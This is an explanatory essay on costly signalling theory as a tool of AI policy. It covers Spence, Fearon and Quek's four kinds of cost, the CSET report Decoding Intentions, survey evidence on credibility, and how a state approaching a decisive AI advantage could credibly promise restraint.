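# Costly signals as an instrument of AI policy

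## What a costly signal is and why AI policy uses them

A costly signal is a statement or action that conveys intent because it costs the sender something, now or later. The usual example from foreign policy is a government that mobilises troops during a crisis. Mobilising is expensive, and a government that cared little about the dispute would probably not do it, so a rival learns something about how much the government cares. Economists worked out the logic in the early 1970s, and political scientists later adapted it to relations between states. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), asking what governments and companies could do to make others believe what they say about how they will build and use the technology.

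### Hidden intentions and cheap talk

A government can photograph a rival's missile silos and estimate how many advanced chips the rival owns, but it can't observe what the rival intends to do with them. Asking doesn't help much. A state that plans to use AI aggressively has good reason to deny it, since a frightened neighbour may arm, cut off its supply of chips or even attack first. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces the difficulty to this incentive to bluff. Even an honest state can't credibly report its intentions, because everyone knows that a liar would report the same thing.

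Economists call a message that costs nothing to send cheap talk. Honest and dishonest senders can send it equally easily, so between adversaries it may have no effect. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) limits this point to highly adversarial settings. Cheap talk works when two drivers meet on a narrow road and wave each other to one side, because neither gains from a crash.

Cheap talk can be informative at first and become less so over time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes online freelance platforms that let workers state, free of charge, how many hours a week they had for new jobs. Employers could rely on the answer early on, but it later lost most of its value. By then, 88.6% of workers claimed to have at least 30 free hours a week, however busy they were, and they were barely more likely to accept an invitation than workers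 who claimed less.

Game theorists call the hidden trait that the receiver wants to know the sender's type. The freelancers were either free or busy, and a state may be restrained or aggressive. A signal is credible when the receiver has good reason to believe it. In a separating outcome, different types act differently, so the receiver can infer the sender's type from its behaviour. If all types act alike, as nearly all the freelancers did, the outcome is called pooling, and behaviour reveals nothing about type.

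### A worked example

Suppose a state announces that it develops AI for peaceful purposes, and offers to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres, the large buildings full of chips where developers train and run AI models. Winning the rival's trust is worth 10 to the state, whether or not it deserves that trust. (The numbers are invented, and the units don't matter.) Opening the data centres costs a benign state 4, because the inspectors will learn some commercial and technical secrets. This is a real worry in proposals for mutual monitoring. According to a War on the Rocks article about the United States and China, each added measure of assurance may expose information of strategic value. Opening the data centres would cost a hostile state 15, because it would give up the same secrets and the inspectors might also find the weapons work it is hiding.

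The benign state has a net gain of 6 if it allows inspection. The hostile state would have a net loss of 5, so it refuses. The rival can therefore tell which type of state it faces from either response.

If the hostile state moves its weapons work to another site before the inspectors arrive, its cost of opening up falls to 8. The trust it hopes to earn is worth 10, so it gains 2 by letting them in. Both types of state now open up, so a rival who thought the two types equally likely before the inspection should still think so afterward. A rival who realizes this may well withhold its trust. Both types may still admit inspectors if refusing would look like a confession.

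| Cost to a benign state | Cost to a hostile state | Benign state's net gain if trusted | Hostile state's net gain if trusted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | +6 | −5 | Only the benign state opens: separating |
| 4 | 8 | +6 | +2 | Both open: pooling |
| 12 | 15 | −2 | −5 | Neither opens: pooling |
| 0 | 15 | +10 | −5 | Only the benign state opens: separating |

A high cost does not by itself make a signal informative. If inspection costs the benign state 12, more than the trust is worth, both states refuse inspection and the rival learns nothing. If it costs the benign state nothing and the hostile state 15, only the benign state accepts, so the rival can tell the two apart. The term "costly signal" is therefore a little misleading. As Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not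 be costly to the honest one. In the example, inspection must cost the benign state less than 10 and the hostile state more than 10.

In practice, the receiver seldom knows what a signal would cost a liar. Suppose the rival thinks a hostile state is equally likely to face a cost of 15 or 8. It would then expect half of all hostile states to open their doors. If the rival began at even odds, seeing open doors should raise its estimate of the chance that the state is benign to two in three, which is useful evidence but well short of proof. An official weighing a proposed gesture should therefore ask what it would cost a government with bad intentions, and whether that government could reduce the cost.

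### From job markets to foreign policy

The reasoning comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which imagines an employer who can't tell good applicants from poor ones until well after hiring them. Each poor applicant (Group I) produces 1 for the employer, and each good applicant (Group II) produces 2. Anyone can acquire education, which in this model adds nothing to what a worker produces. Reaching education level y costs a member of Group I y in money, time and effort, but costs a member of Group II only y/2.

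Suppose the employer believes that everyone with education of at least some level y* belongs to Group II, and pays a wage of 2 to those who reach it and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will then acquire either exactly y* or nothing, since any other amount is wasted. Group I gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. Group II acquires y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, the two groups separate and new hires turn out as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to change the belief. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming. The result depends on the assumption that education costs the more productive workers less, because otherwise everyone would invest in the same way.

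Several of Spence's other results also matter for policy. Raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 separates the two groups no better and only costs Group II more. Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If the groups are of equal size and nobody signals, the employer pays everybody the average, 1.5. With signalling, Group I gets 1 and Group II keeps less than 1.5 after paying for its education. It can also be stable for everyone to get the education, because anyone without it would look like a member of Group I, and the employer then learns nothing from it. Finally, a suitable signal may not exist. If applicants could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would not set Group II apart, and three would cost more than the increase in wages. Governments with only a few possible signals on AI may face the same problem.

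Spence was writing about people who enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but states deal with one another for decades, so their reputations are among the things they can put at stake. The economist Thomas Schelling had recognized the value of this in the 1950s. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), the United States then needed to make its threats to fight for distant interests believable, and Schelling argued that a state gains credibility by tying its own hands.

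Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, brought these ideas together in a formal model of a state that wants to show how much it cares about an issue. Its leaders can make a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking, or they can spend money at once, for example by mobilising troops. Quek later added two kinds of cost. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a long confusion between commitment and signalling. A commitment changes what a government will later want to do, while a signal reveals what it already wants, and one action can do both.

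In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never take on the cost and then give way when challenged. They do better on average with the public commitment, although it carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the first result fits history imperfectly, and left open why the logic that rules out bluffing in the model fails in some real cases. Quek likewise describes the later evidence on whether costly signals work as mixed. The theory is useful for explaining what makes a signal informative in principle, but less reliable for predicting what a particular foreign ministry will conclude from one.

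### Threats and reassurance

The leaders in Fearon's account want to look tough, but in AI policy a government often needs to look harmless. A sender making a threat is tempted to exaggerate how much it cares, while one offering reassurance is tempted to exaggerate how well its goals fit with the other side's. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder, and one of his reasons follows directly from the arithmetic above. A leader who publicly vows to fight, and means it, never incurs the penalty for backing down. But the usual ways of showing peaceful intent, such as cutting forces or giving up an efficient offensive weapon, leave even an honest state more exposed to third parties. Honest states therefore hesitate and send weaker signals, which dishonest states can copy. Yoder doesn't conclude that reassurance is impossible, and threats often depend on it. The threat "stop or I'll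 shoot", for example, is useless without the implied promise not to shoot someone who stops.

Reassurance is worth attempting only if the receiver is unsure of the sender's goals, those goals are not hopelessly opposed to the receiver's own, and the receiver can protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. The last condition may well hold for AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a rival that expects the United States to gain an overwhelming lead in AI and fears for its own survival. Such a rival might take extreme preventive action, including war, while it still could. This danger exists even if the fear is unjustified, so the paper applies costly signaling theory to showing restraint rather than resolve.

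### Why intentions about AI are hard to read

Part of the trouble is that the same AI model can help a student, a hospital or an army, whereas a tank has few peaceful uses. Inspecting the model won't show which use its owner intends. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the US election of November 2024, the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that outsiders struggle to check even narrow technologies, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal. His standard for a benign AI developer is that outsiders should have high confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it has no plans to do deliberate harm. They should also be able to see signs of any change of plan early enough to act. He knew of no pre-release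 test of a commercial system that had come close to that standard.

Software is also easy to hide and change. Arms inspectors can count warheads, but software "leaves nothing to weigh or count", according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. An operator can show an inspector one version of a program and run another the next morning. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), who studied past arms control for lessons about AI, think verification (outsiders checking that a claim is true) is difficult for any military capability that rests on software, though they think several methods could work. This difficulty affects promises governments have already made, such as the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping human control over nuclear weapons, cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Both sides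 may be sincere, but if neither government can inspect the other's command systems, neither can expect to catch a breach, and a dishonest government gives up little by making a promise it could break unnoticed.

Hardware is a partial exception. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for monitoring computing power because the most advanced models need enormous amounts of it, the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and the data centres that supply it are far easier to detect than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspection of data centres is therefore a natural example of a signal. It can show outsiders how much computing a state is doing and where, but rivals mostly fear what the computing is for, which is much harder to establish.

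It can also be unclear whose intentions matter. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies lead the development of AI, and their interests may differ from those of the country in which they are based. The line between company and government is also blurred. Patell and Guest note that the US Department of Defense has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and that foreign observers may assume closer ties than exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as a measure of American state power. The company had, in effect, sent a signal on behalf of a government that hadn't chosen to send one. Conversely, Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* observes that civilian developers don't design with military uses in mind, so their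 stated purposes are a poor guide to what an army might later do with the product.

### *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The report brought costly signals into the mainstream of AI policy. Some months earlier, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had already connected the two subjects, using signalling theory to examine how technology companies could show one another that they were behaving well. It stressed that a signal works only if the community that receives it interprets it as intended. *Decoding Intentions* addressed governments as well as companies, and drew on the foreign-policy literature that descends from Fearon.

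The paper argues that costly signals are a neglected instrument of AI policy. As governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems, they may misjudge one another's intentions and end up in a conflict that none of them wanted. Policymakers can lower that risk by putting something at stake behind their words. The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down or fails to keep its word. Taken literally, this covers only penalties for a broken promise, but the paper also counts money spent at the outset, whatever the sender does later. The definition also leaves out the comparison between honest and dishonest senders that Spence's result depends on. Outsiders would learn little about a developer's intentions from a licensing requirement for algorithms, one of the measures the paper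 lists, if careful and reckless developers could get the licence equally easily.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner test the idea on three cases: military AI and autonomous weapons, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects rights and privacy, and the release of large language models by private companies. The cases made them more cautious. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline, and each side knew who was at the other end. By contrast, CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* stresses that many more actors now send signals, some unintentionally, and that a company may assess the costs quite differently from a government. Officials and executives in the same country strengthen each other's credibility when their messages are compatible, but a foreign analyst who sees conflicting messages has to guess which one counts.

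The report's main warning is that signals carry trade-offs. Openness makes a claim easier to believe but can also compromise privacy or security. A signal may also do its sender more harm than planned, for instance by straining relations with partners who don't share the values it expresses. Senders therefore have to decide not only whether to "conceal or reveal" a capability, but also how to reveal it and through which channel. That December, Daniels made the argument to a wider public in *Costly signaling* (2023), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about the Biden administration's executive order on AI. One of the report's more practical suggestions is that governments build costly signals into tabletop exercises, in which officials play through simulated crises, and invite competitors as well as allies, so that each side learns how the other interprets its signals before a real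 crisis.

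## Choosing the kind and size of cost

A government that wants to make its statements about AI credible has to decide when it will bear the cost and whether that cost will depend on what it does later. Quek sorted costly signals by these two choices in a 2021 article in the *American Political Science Review*. Earlier work had recognized only the two kinds of cost in Fearon's model, money spent at once and the penalty for breaking a public commitment. These differ in both timing and conditionality, so two other combinations are possible, and Quek named them.

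| | Sender pays whatever it does | Amount depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tied-hands cost |

A sender can't recover a sunk cost. An installment cost falls due in the future, and the sender can't avoid it. The sender incurs a tied-hands cost only if it breaks its commitment. It incurs a reducible cost now and recovers some or all of it by keeping its commitment.

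### How each cost changes incentives

A small model that Quek adapts from Fearon shows why the distinction matters. A defender holds something it values at v. If a challenger tries to take it, the defender can give way and get nothing, or fight, with probability p of winning and a cost of war c. Fighting is then worth pv − c on average. Before the challenge, the defender can send a signal of size m. If the signal's cost is reducible, the defender recovers a share δ of it by fighting.

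| Kind of cost | Value of fighting | Value of giving way | Defender fights if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | pv − c | 0 | pv > c |
| Sunk | pv − c − m | −m | pv > c |
| Tied-hands | pv − c | −m | pv > c − m |
| Reducible | pv − c − m + δm | −m | pv > c − δm |

Suppose the prize is worth 10, the chance of winning is one half and war costs 6. For a defender that has sent no signal, fighting is worth −1 and giving way is worth 0, so it gives way. If it has sunk a cost of 3, fighting is worth −4 and giving way −3, so it still gives way. With a tied-hands cost of 3, which it incurs only if it gives way, fighting is worth −1 and giving way −3, so it fights. A fully reducible cost of 3 has the same effect, because the defender recovers all of it by fighting. If it could recover only a quarter, fighting would be worth −3.25 and giving way −3, so it would give way.

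A sunk cost gives the defender no new reason to keep its word, because the defender bears it either way. The same is true of an installment cost that the defender can't escape. Such costs can still persuade a challenger, but only by showing how much the defender already values the prize, since a defender that values it highly will accept a larger cost to keep challengers away. Tied-hands and reducible costs can show this too, and they also give the defender a new reason to keep its word.

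### Sunk costs

Troop mobilisation is the standard example of a sunk cost, but Quek stresses that it is impure. Mobilising also improves the army's chance of winning and, unless done in complete secrecy, exposes the leader to criticism for backing down later. In the pure case, the sender burns money and gets only a chance to show how much it cares.

CSET lists two examples of sunk costs for AI: licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, and large investments in AI testing facilities. Licensing fits the category badly because the government imposes the requirement but companies bear most of the expense, and they continue to do so each year until the government changes the rules.

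A test facility fits better, since the government has spent the money once the building is up. But the spending may not be evidence of restraint. An aggressive military needs to know that its weapons work, so a test range may be at least as useful to it as to a cautious one. The design of the facility can change this. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes both shared testbeds for AI hardware and a "fully verifiable data center". A state with something to hide would get less use out of a building designed to let others check what happens inside than out of an ordinary testbed.

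CSET defines costly signals only by the penalty for backing down, which fits tied hands but not sunk costs. Once a government has spent money on an expensive facility, it is as free to break its promise as it was before. An official who relied on CSET's definition might wrongly assume that the spending binds the government to its promise.

### Tied-hands costs

Fearon's example of tied hands, which Quek cites, is President Clinton's preparation to intervene in Haiti. The large-scale mobilisation cost money, but it also created large audience costs, the penalties leaders suffer for going back on a public commitment. For AI, CSET's examples of tied hands are national policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test and evaluate models.

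A testing pledge belongs in this category only if somebody can tell when the sender has broken it. A government that promises to "test and evaluate" its models can keep its word by running one easy test. If it promises instead that no model will go to the armed forces until a named laboratory has published the results of named tests, a journalist or a foreign embassy could point to a breach, and the government would have something to lose.

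How much a government would lose by breaking its word is uncertain. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds evidence consistent with audience costs, but thinner evidence that they are usually large enough to make a government keep its word. A historical study that Quek cites found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of a dozen crises between great powers.

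The penalty can also shrink after the leader has made the commitment. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, found in experiments that the other side in a dispute can reduce the public penalty a leader faces for backing down from a threat by making counterthreats, offering reassurance or appealing to shared norms. A rival would not want to weaken a promise of restraint in this way, but the government that made the promise might. If it could persuade its own public that the rival had cheated first, it might face little penalty for breaking its word.

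### Installment costs

Quek's main example of an installment cost is the maintenance of a US nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and Quek cites a total of $384 million for building special nuclear infrastructure inside existing European airbases. Quek estimates that maintaining a single base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year. The United States also takes on a continuing risk of accident, misuse or loss of control, which may impress observers more than the money does.

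The sender cannot escape some installment costs, for instance when dismantling an installation would cost more than maintaining it. It can stop paying others, so a receiver will discount these both because the payments lie in the future and because they may never come. The sender may then need a separate public commitment to convince the receiver that it will keep paying.

CSET's AI examples are sustained verification of AI systems and accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres. Chip accounting creates recurring costs because staff have to maintain the tools and every report reveals something about what the data centre is doing. But a government that can end the reporting next year hasn't committed itself to much. Equipment that it could remove only at great expense would create costs closer to the inescapable kind Quek describes.

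A more basic reason the example fits poorly is that chip accounts are useful to a rival mainly for the information they contain. Accurate accounts show how much computing a data centre has done, and they would be just as informative if they cost nothing to produce. The costly signal is the decision to accept continued scrutiny, which is more costly for a government that has something to hide.

### Reducible costs

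A government that builds bomb shelters for civilians pays for them immediately but recovers part of the cost if war comes, because fewer of its people die. The shelters make its threat to fight more believable even if they don't help the army win. Quek describes three ways a sender can recover such a cost by carrying out its threat. It may have paid for part of the war in advance, for example by buying ammunition it would need anyway. It may have made war less damaging, as with the shelters. Or its leader may gain politically, because a leader who raised taxes for defence looks far-sighted if war breaks out and foolish if it doesn't.

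CSET gives three AI examples: investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand; commitments to help develop standards for AI investment; and alternative design principles for AI systems. A commitment to help write standards looks more like a tied-hands promise, since the sender spends little at the start. Interpretability costs money up front, but the developer may earn it back in ways unrelated to keeping a promise. A model that engineers understand is easier to repair and perhaps easier to sell, and a reckless developer would benefit from that too.

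Spending on interpretability is a reducible cost if it comes with a promise that the spending makes cheaper to keep. Suppose a government agency spends heavily on interpretability and promises to use only systems whose decisions its staff can explain. Keeping that promise is now cheaper because the agency has already done much of the work, and going back to opaque systems would waste the investment.

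Reducible costs may work better for promises of restraint than for threats. If a state builds shelters and deters its enemy, it never recovers the money, because there is no war in which to use them. But a state that promises restraint can recover its costs by keeping its promise, for example if it places assets in escrow, as Patell and Guest suggest.

### Breaking a mixed signal into parts

Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba and warned Americans to expect months of sacrifice. Sending the ships was a sunk cost, keeping them there was an installment cost, and the televised announcement put Kennedy's reputation at stake. Kennedy also said that the families of US personnel had left the base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba, which reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war. Quek counts this evacuation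 as a reducible cost, along with a reported order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. News of the hospital order reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. He also received reports around then that US forces had moved to a higher state of alert and that an invasion was close, so we can't know how much the hospital order influenced him.

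An official can break down the costs of a planned AI signal in the same way. Imagine that a government builds a centre for testing military AI and publicly promises that its armed forces will use no AI system that hasn't passed the centre's tests. Construction costs 100 (the numbers are again invented). If the forces do send every system to the centre, they save 40 on testing elsewhere, so 40 of the construction cost is reducible and 60 is sunk. Upkeep will cost 50 over the next few years. The government has contracts it can't cancel for 20 of this, but it could save the other 30 by closing the centre. Breaking the promise would cause a scandal that the government would pay 30 to avoid.

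| Part of the signal | Kind of cost | Cost if the promise is kept | Cost if the promise is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction the government can't recover | Sunk | 60 | 60 |
| Construction it recovers by using the centre | Reducible | 0 | 40 |
| Upkeep under fixed contracts | Installment | 20 | 20 |
| Upkeep it could cancel | Installment, but escapable | 30 | 0 |
| Public promise | Tied-hands | 0 | 30 |
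| Total | | 110 | 150 |

The government can truthfully announce that it is spending 150 on the centre, 100 for construction and 50 for upkeep, but breaking the promise would cost it only 40 more than keeping it. If it expected to gain more than 40 by rushing untested systems into service, it would do so. The upkeep weakens the promise because the government could cancel it and save money by closing the centre. A longer contract for the same upkeep would remove that incentive without adding to the budget.

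The sunk 60 and the fixed 20 give the government no reason to keep its promise, so they work as signals only if a government that planned to cheat would have been less willing to spend them. On the day of the announcement, the government has spent nothing, and it may still cancel the construction. Quek similarly points out that the sunk cost of a nuclear base begins with the building work, not with the speech.

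### Four experiments on credibility

On 5 and 6 December 2017, Quek ran four survey experiments, one for each kind of cost, with 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read that countries X and Z were in a territorial dispute, and that X had threatened to go to war unless Z withdrew. Each person then read about one randomly chosen kind of cost, with a size of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. The 12 resulting groups had about 140 people each.

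In the sunk-cost experiment, participants learned that X had paid the cost and could not get it back. In the tied-hands version, X would pay only if it failed to carry out the threat. In the installment version, X would pay over time, whatever it did. In the reducible version, X had already paid but would get the full amount back if it carried out the threat. Quek then asked participants whether X was likely to follow through if Z stayed put, and how strongly they held that view. Together, the two answers gave a credibility score from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

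| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

Small costs often added no credibility. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a threat that cost 2 scored slightly lower than one that cost nothing. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they don't show that a small cost reduces credibility. Quek connects the pattern to Fearon's conjecture that when a sender could have paid more but chose to pay little, observers may conclude that it doesn't care very much. The participants could draw that conclusion because they had seen that the scale went up to 10.

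Reducible costs were the exception. Credibility rose by almost a full point as the cost increased from 0 to 2, and by almost another point from 2 to 10. If the size of the cost made no difference, increases at least this large would each occur less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). Quek tentatively suggests that people find it natural for a sender to want its money back, even when the sum is small.

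This suggests that a government with a limited budget would do better to fund one gesture that a rival will recognise as expensive than several token ones. The rival will probably judge the amount against the government's other AI spending, so a testing fund that looks generous to the agency receiving it may look trivial beside a national programme of data centres. If a government can afford only a small signal, the experiments suggest choosing one whose cost it would recover by keeping its word.

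### How strong the evidence is

The four groups that read about a free threat should have given similar answers, since X paid nothing in every case. Their averages ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that wide between groups of this size, so the wording probably caused it. "X will pay a cost of 0" may sound firmer than saying that X "gets back" 0. Whatever the cause, scores from different experiments aren't comparable. The higher score for the high tied-hands cost (4.91) than for the high sunk cost (4.27) therefore doesn't show that tying hands is more credible.

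The different starting points also complicate the main finding about reducible costs. Reducible costs started lowest and rose most, but ended at 4.95, almost level with tied-hands costs. Part of their advantage may come from having had more room to rise. The rise and the effect of a small reducible cost are both well established, but it is much less clear whether a government should prefer reducible costs to tied-hands costs.

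For installment costs, the difference between paying nothing and paying 10 was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). This is weak evidence, but it isn't evidence that installment costs don't work. Judging from the p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.8 points, and the upper end of that range is close to the effect Quek found for sunk costs. The difference between low and high installment costs was half a point (p = 0.040).

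The tied-hands result is only a little firmer, with a rise of 0.46 and a p-value of 0.035. The difference between that rise and the 0.35 for installment costs is far too small to be meaningful. Quek reports 12 comparisons, three for each kind of cost, and with that many, one or two p-values near 0.04 can easily occur by chance. A strict correction would require p-values below about 0.004. The result for high sunk costs would pass that test, as would all the reducible-cost results. The advantage of high tied-hands costs over low ones would also pass (p = 0.001), but their advantage over free threats would not.

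Foreign ministry officials may not think like American survey participants. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon put a similar question to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk and tied-hands signals both affected how resolved the sender seemed, to leaders as well as to the public. This is reassuring about the two older kinds of cost, but it doesn't show how officials would react to installment and reducible costs.

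Quek also made the participants' task easier than an official's would be. They knew exactly what X had paid, on a common scale, and in the reducible version they knew that X would get everything back. Quek kept the scenario this simple to isolate the effect of each kind of cost. An intelligence analyst who looks at a new test centre has to estimate what it cost the government that built it, how much of that money the government can recover, and what the centre would have cost a government with other plans, and could get any of these wrong.

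### From threats to promises of restraint

The largest gap between the experiments and AI policy is that country X was making a threat, and the case for sunk costs depends on this. A state that cares a lot about a territory gains more from scaring off a challenger than a state that cares little, so it will burn more money to do so. When the signal is a promise of restraint, the insincere state may be the one that gains more. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power gains more from keeping its rivals calm than a restrained state does, because it can exploit them later.

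Suppose that a rival's trust is worth 10 to a benign state, as in the earlier example of inspections, but is now worth 14 to a hostile state that plans to abuse it. If the signal is burning money, the sum must exceed 14 to deter the hostile state, but the benign state won't pay more than 10, so no amount separates them. An installment cost that both states must pay in full fails for the same reason. Inspections could separate them because their cost falls mainly on a state that cheats.

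Tied-hands costs have this property in principle, but the penalty may be missing in practice. Yoder reports that in some experiments audiences at home punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, and that in others they didn't punish broken assurances at all. Voters who distrust the rival may even approve of the breach.

Concern for its reputation abroad may also deter a government from breaking a promise. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* describes a survey experiment in the United States about hypothetical military buildups by China and Japan. When a country broke a commitment to peace, respondents found its future commitments less credible, especially if the country was a rival. So breaking a promise of restraint in AI may hurt a government even if its own voters don't care, provided it expects to need other countries' trust again.

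Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, because the sender has a material reason to keep its word and doesn't depend on an audience to punish it. The amount at stake still has to exceed what the sender could gain by cheating. Quek's strong results for reducible costs are encouraging, but they come from a scenario in which the sender got its money back by going to war.

### When a small cost can be enough

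Token signals failed in three of Quek's experiments partly because observers had no way to know what a small payment meant. Sawada and colleagues show that, in theory, a state can solve this problem by adopting a rule in advance. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, the state fixes in law which visible action it will take if it cares a lot and which it will take if it cares little. It doesn't promise to fight. Because the rival can learn from the rule what each action means, the difference in cost between the actions no longer has to be large enough to deter a bluffer, and the state can use the least costly action that the rival will notice.

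The paper's nearest real example is DEFCON, the US system of military alert levels, which links each level of threat to prearranged actions. During the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Russians would know at once if the United States relaxed its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. A signal of this kind can also have the opposite of its usual meaning. A state that will probably turn out to be resolved saves money by adopting a rule under which only an unresolved state has to pay, so that doing nothing signals resolve.

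Whether such a rule works better than tying its hands depends on how large a penalty the state can create for backing down. If the penalty can be big enough to rule out bluffing, tying its hands serves the state better on average, as in Fearon's model, though it may then have to fight over something it would otherwise have given up. If the state can create only small penalties, it will be tempted to bluff and rivals will be tempted to test it, so the prearranged rule serves it better and carries a lower risk of war.

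Sawada and colleagues model deterrence, so applying the idea to restraint in AI takes some guesswork. A legislature might require a public notice whenever the government transfers an AI model from civilian to military use. A notice costs almost nothing, but if the agency responsible always obeyed the law, a rival could infer from the absence of a notice that no transfer had taken place. The rival might learn less from a large test centre. But the rule has to bind the government even after it has learned what it wants to do. A rival that can't observe the transfers has to trust the agency that files the notices, which works for the government whose intentions are in doubt.

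## Promising restraint when one side may become much stronger

A government may believe that another state's AI programme will soon give that state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. The government may then prefer to fight while it still can, because waiting could leave it at the other state's mercy. The leading state therefore has more need to convince its rivals that it won't abuse its power as it gets closer to overwhelming them.

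Patell and Guest examine this problem with the United States as the leading state. They use "restraint" to mean choosing not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. The promise therefore limits how the leading state would use its advantage but leaves it free to keep developing AI.

### Would a rival really strike?

Nobody knows whether AI can produce such an advantage. To gain one, a state would have to be nearly safe from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why a rival might not attack the state's AI programme first. The rival's officials may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear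 power, since China and the United States lead the field, and it's hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

But Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a state might take a similar risk if the other side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at increasing speed. A race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. A government that fell behind might first try something short of war. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that either Washington or Beijing might threaten to sabotage the other's data centres with cyberattacks.

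### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that a decisive advantage makes much worse. In the power-shift problem, a signal sent now has to be informative about how the sender would behave once it is far stronger. A state may behave well now because others can punish it, so a rival can learn little from that behavior about what the state would do once they can't. Penalties may also become less effective. A sum of money that would hurt the United States today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

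The type-shift problem is that the sender's intentions may change. Standard signalling models treat a state's type as fixed, but governments replace their personnel, and people in office change their minds. Even a rival that trusts the current president has to guess who will be in charge when the advantage arrives and how that much power will change them. No official has ever held such power, so anyone's past conduct is weak evidence of how they would use it, and the rival may assume the worst.

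A promise of restraint has to hold both when an election changes a state's type without making it stronger and when a technical breakthrough makes it much stronger under the same president.

Yoder shows that a rising state's threats become more believable as it grows, while its promises of peace become less believable. Its threat to fight for an island gains credibility because fighting will only get easier, but a hostile state would also promise peace and wait until it was stronger. American analysts faced this difficulty in judging China's intentions in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with institutions led by the United States, but a hostile China would have had good reason to do the same, since cooperation let it grow without provoking opposition. The United States hedged with competitive measures short of war.

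### The game, step by step

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to this situation. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal, which the rival sees before deciding whether to start a preventive war. If the rival starts a war, the game ends. Otherwise the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival. The table gives the payoffs, using invented numbers, before any cost of signalling is subtracted.

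| Outcome | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early war | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Advantage left unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domination | 0 | +50 | −100 |

Without a signal, the rival can either strike and lose 20 for certain, or wait and risk losing 100 if it is dominated. It will strike if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%.

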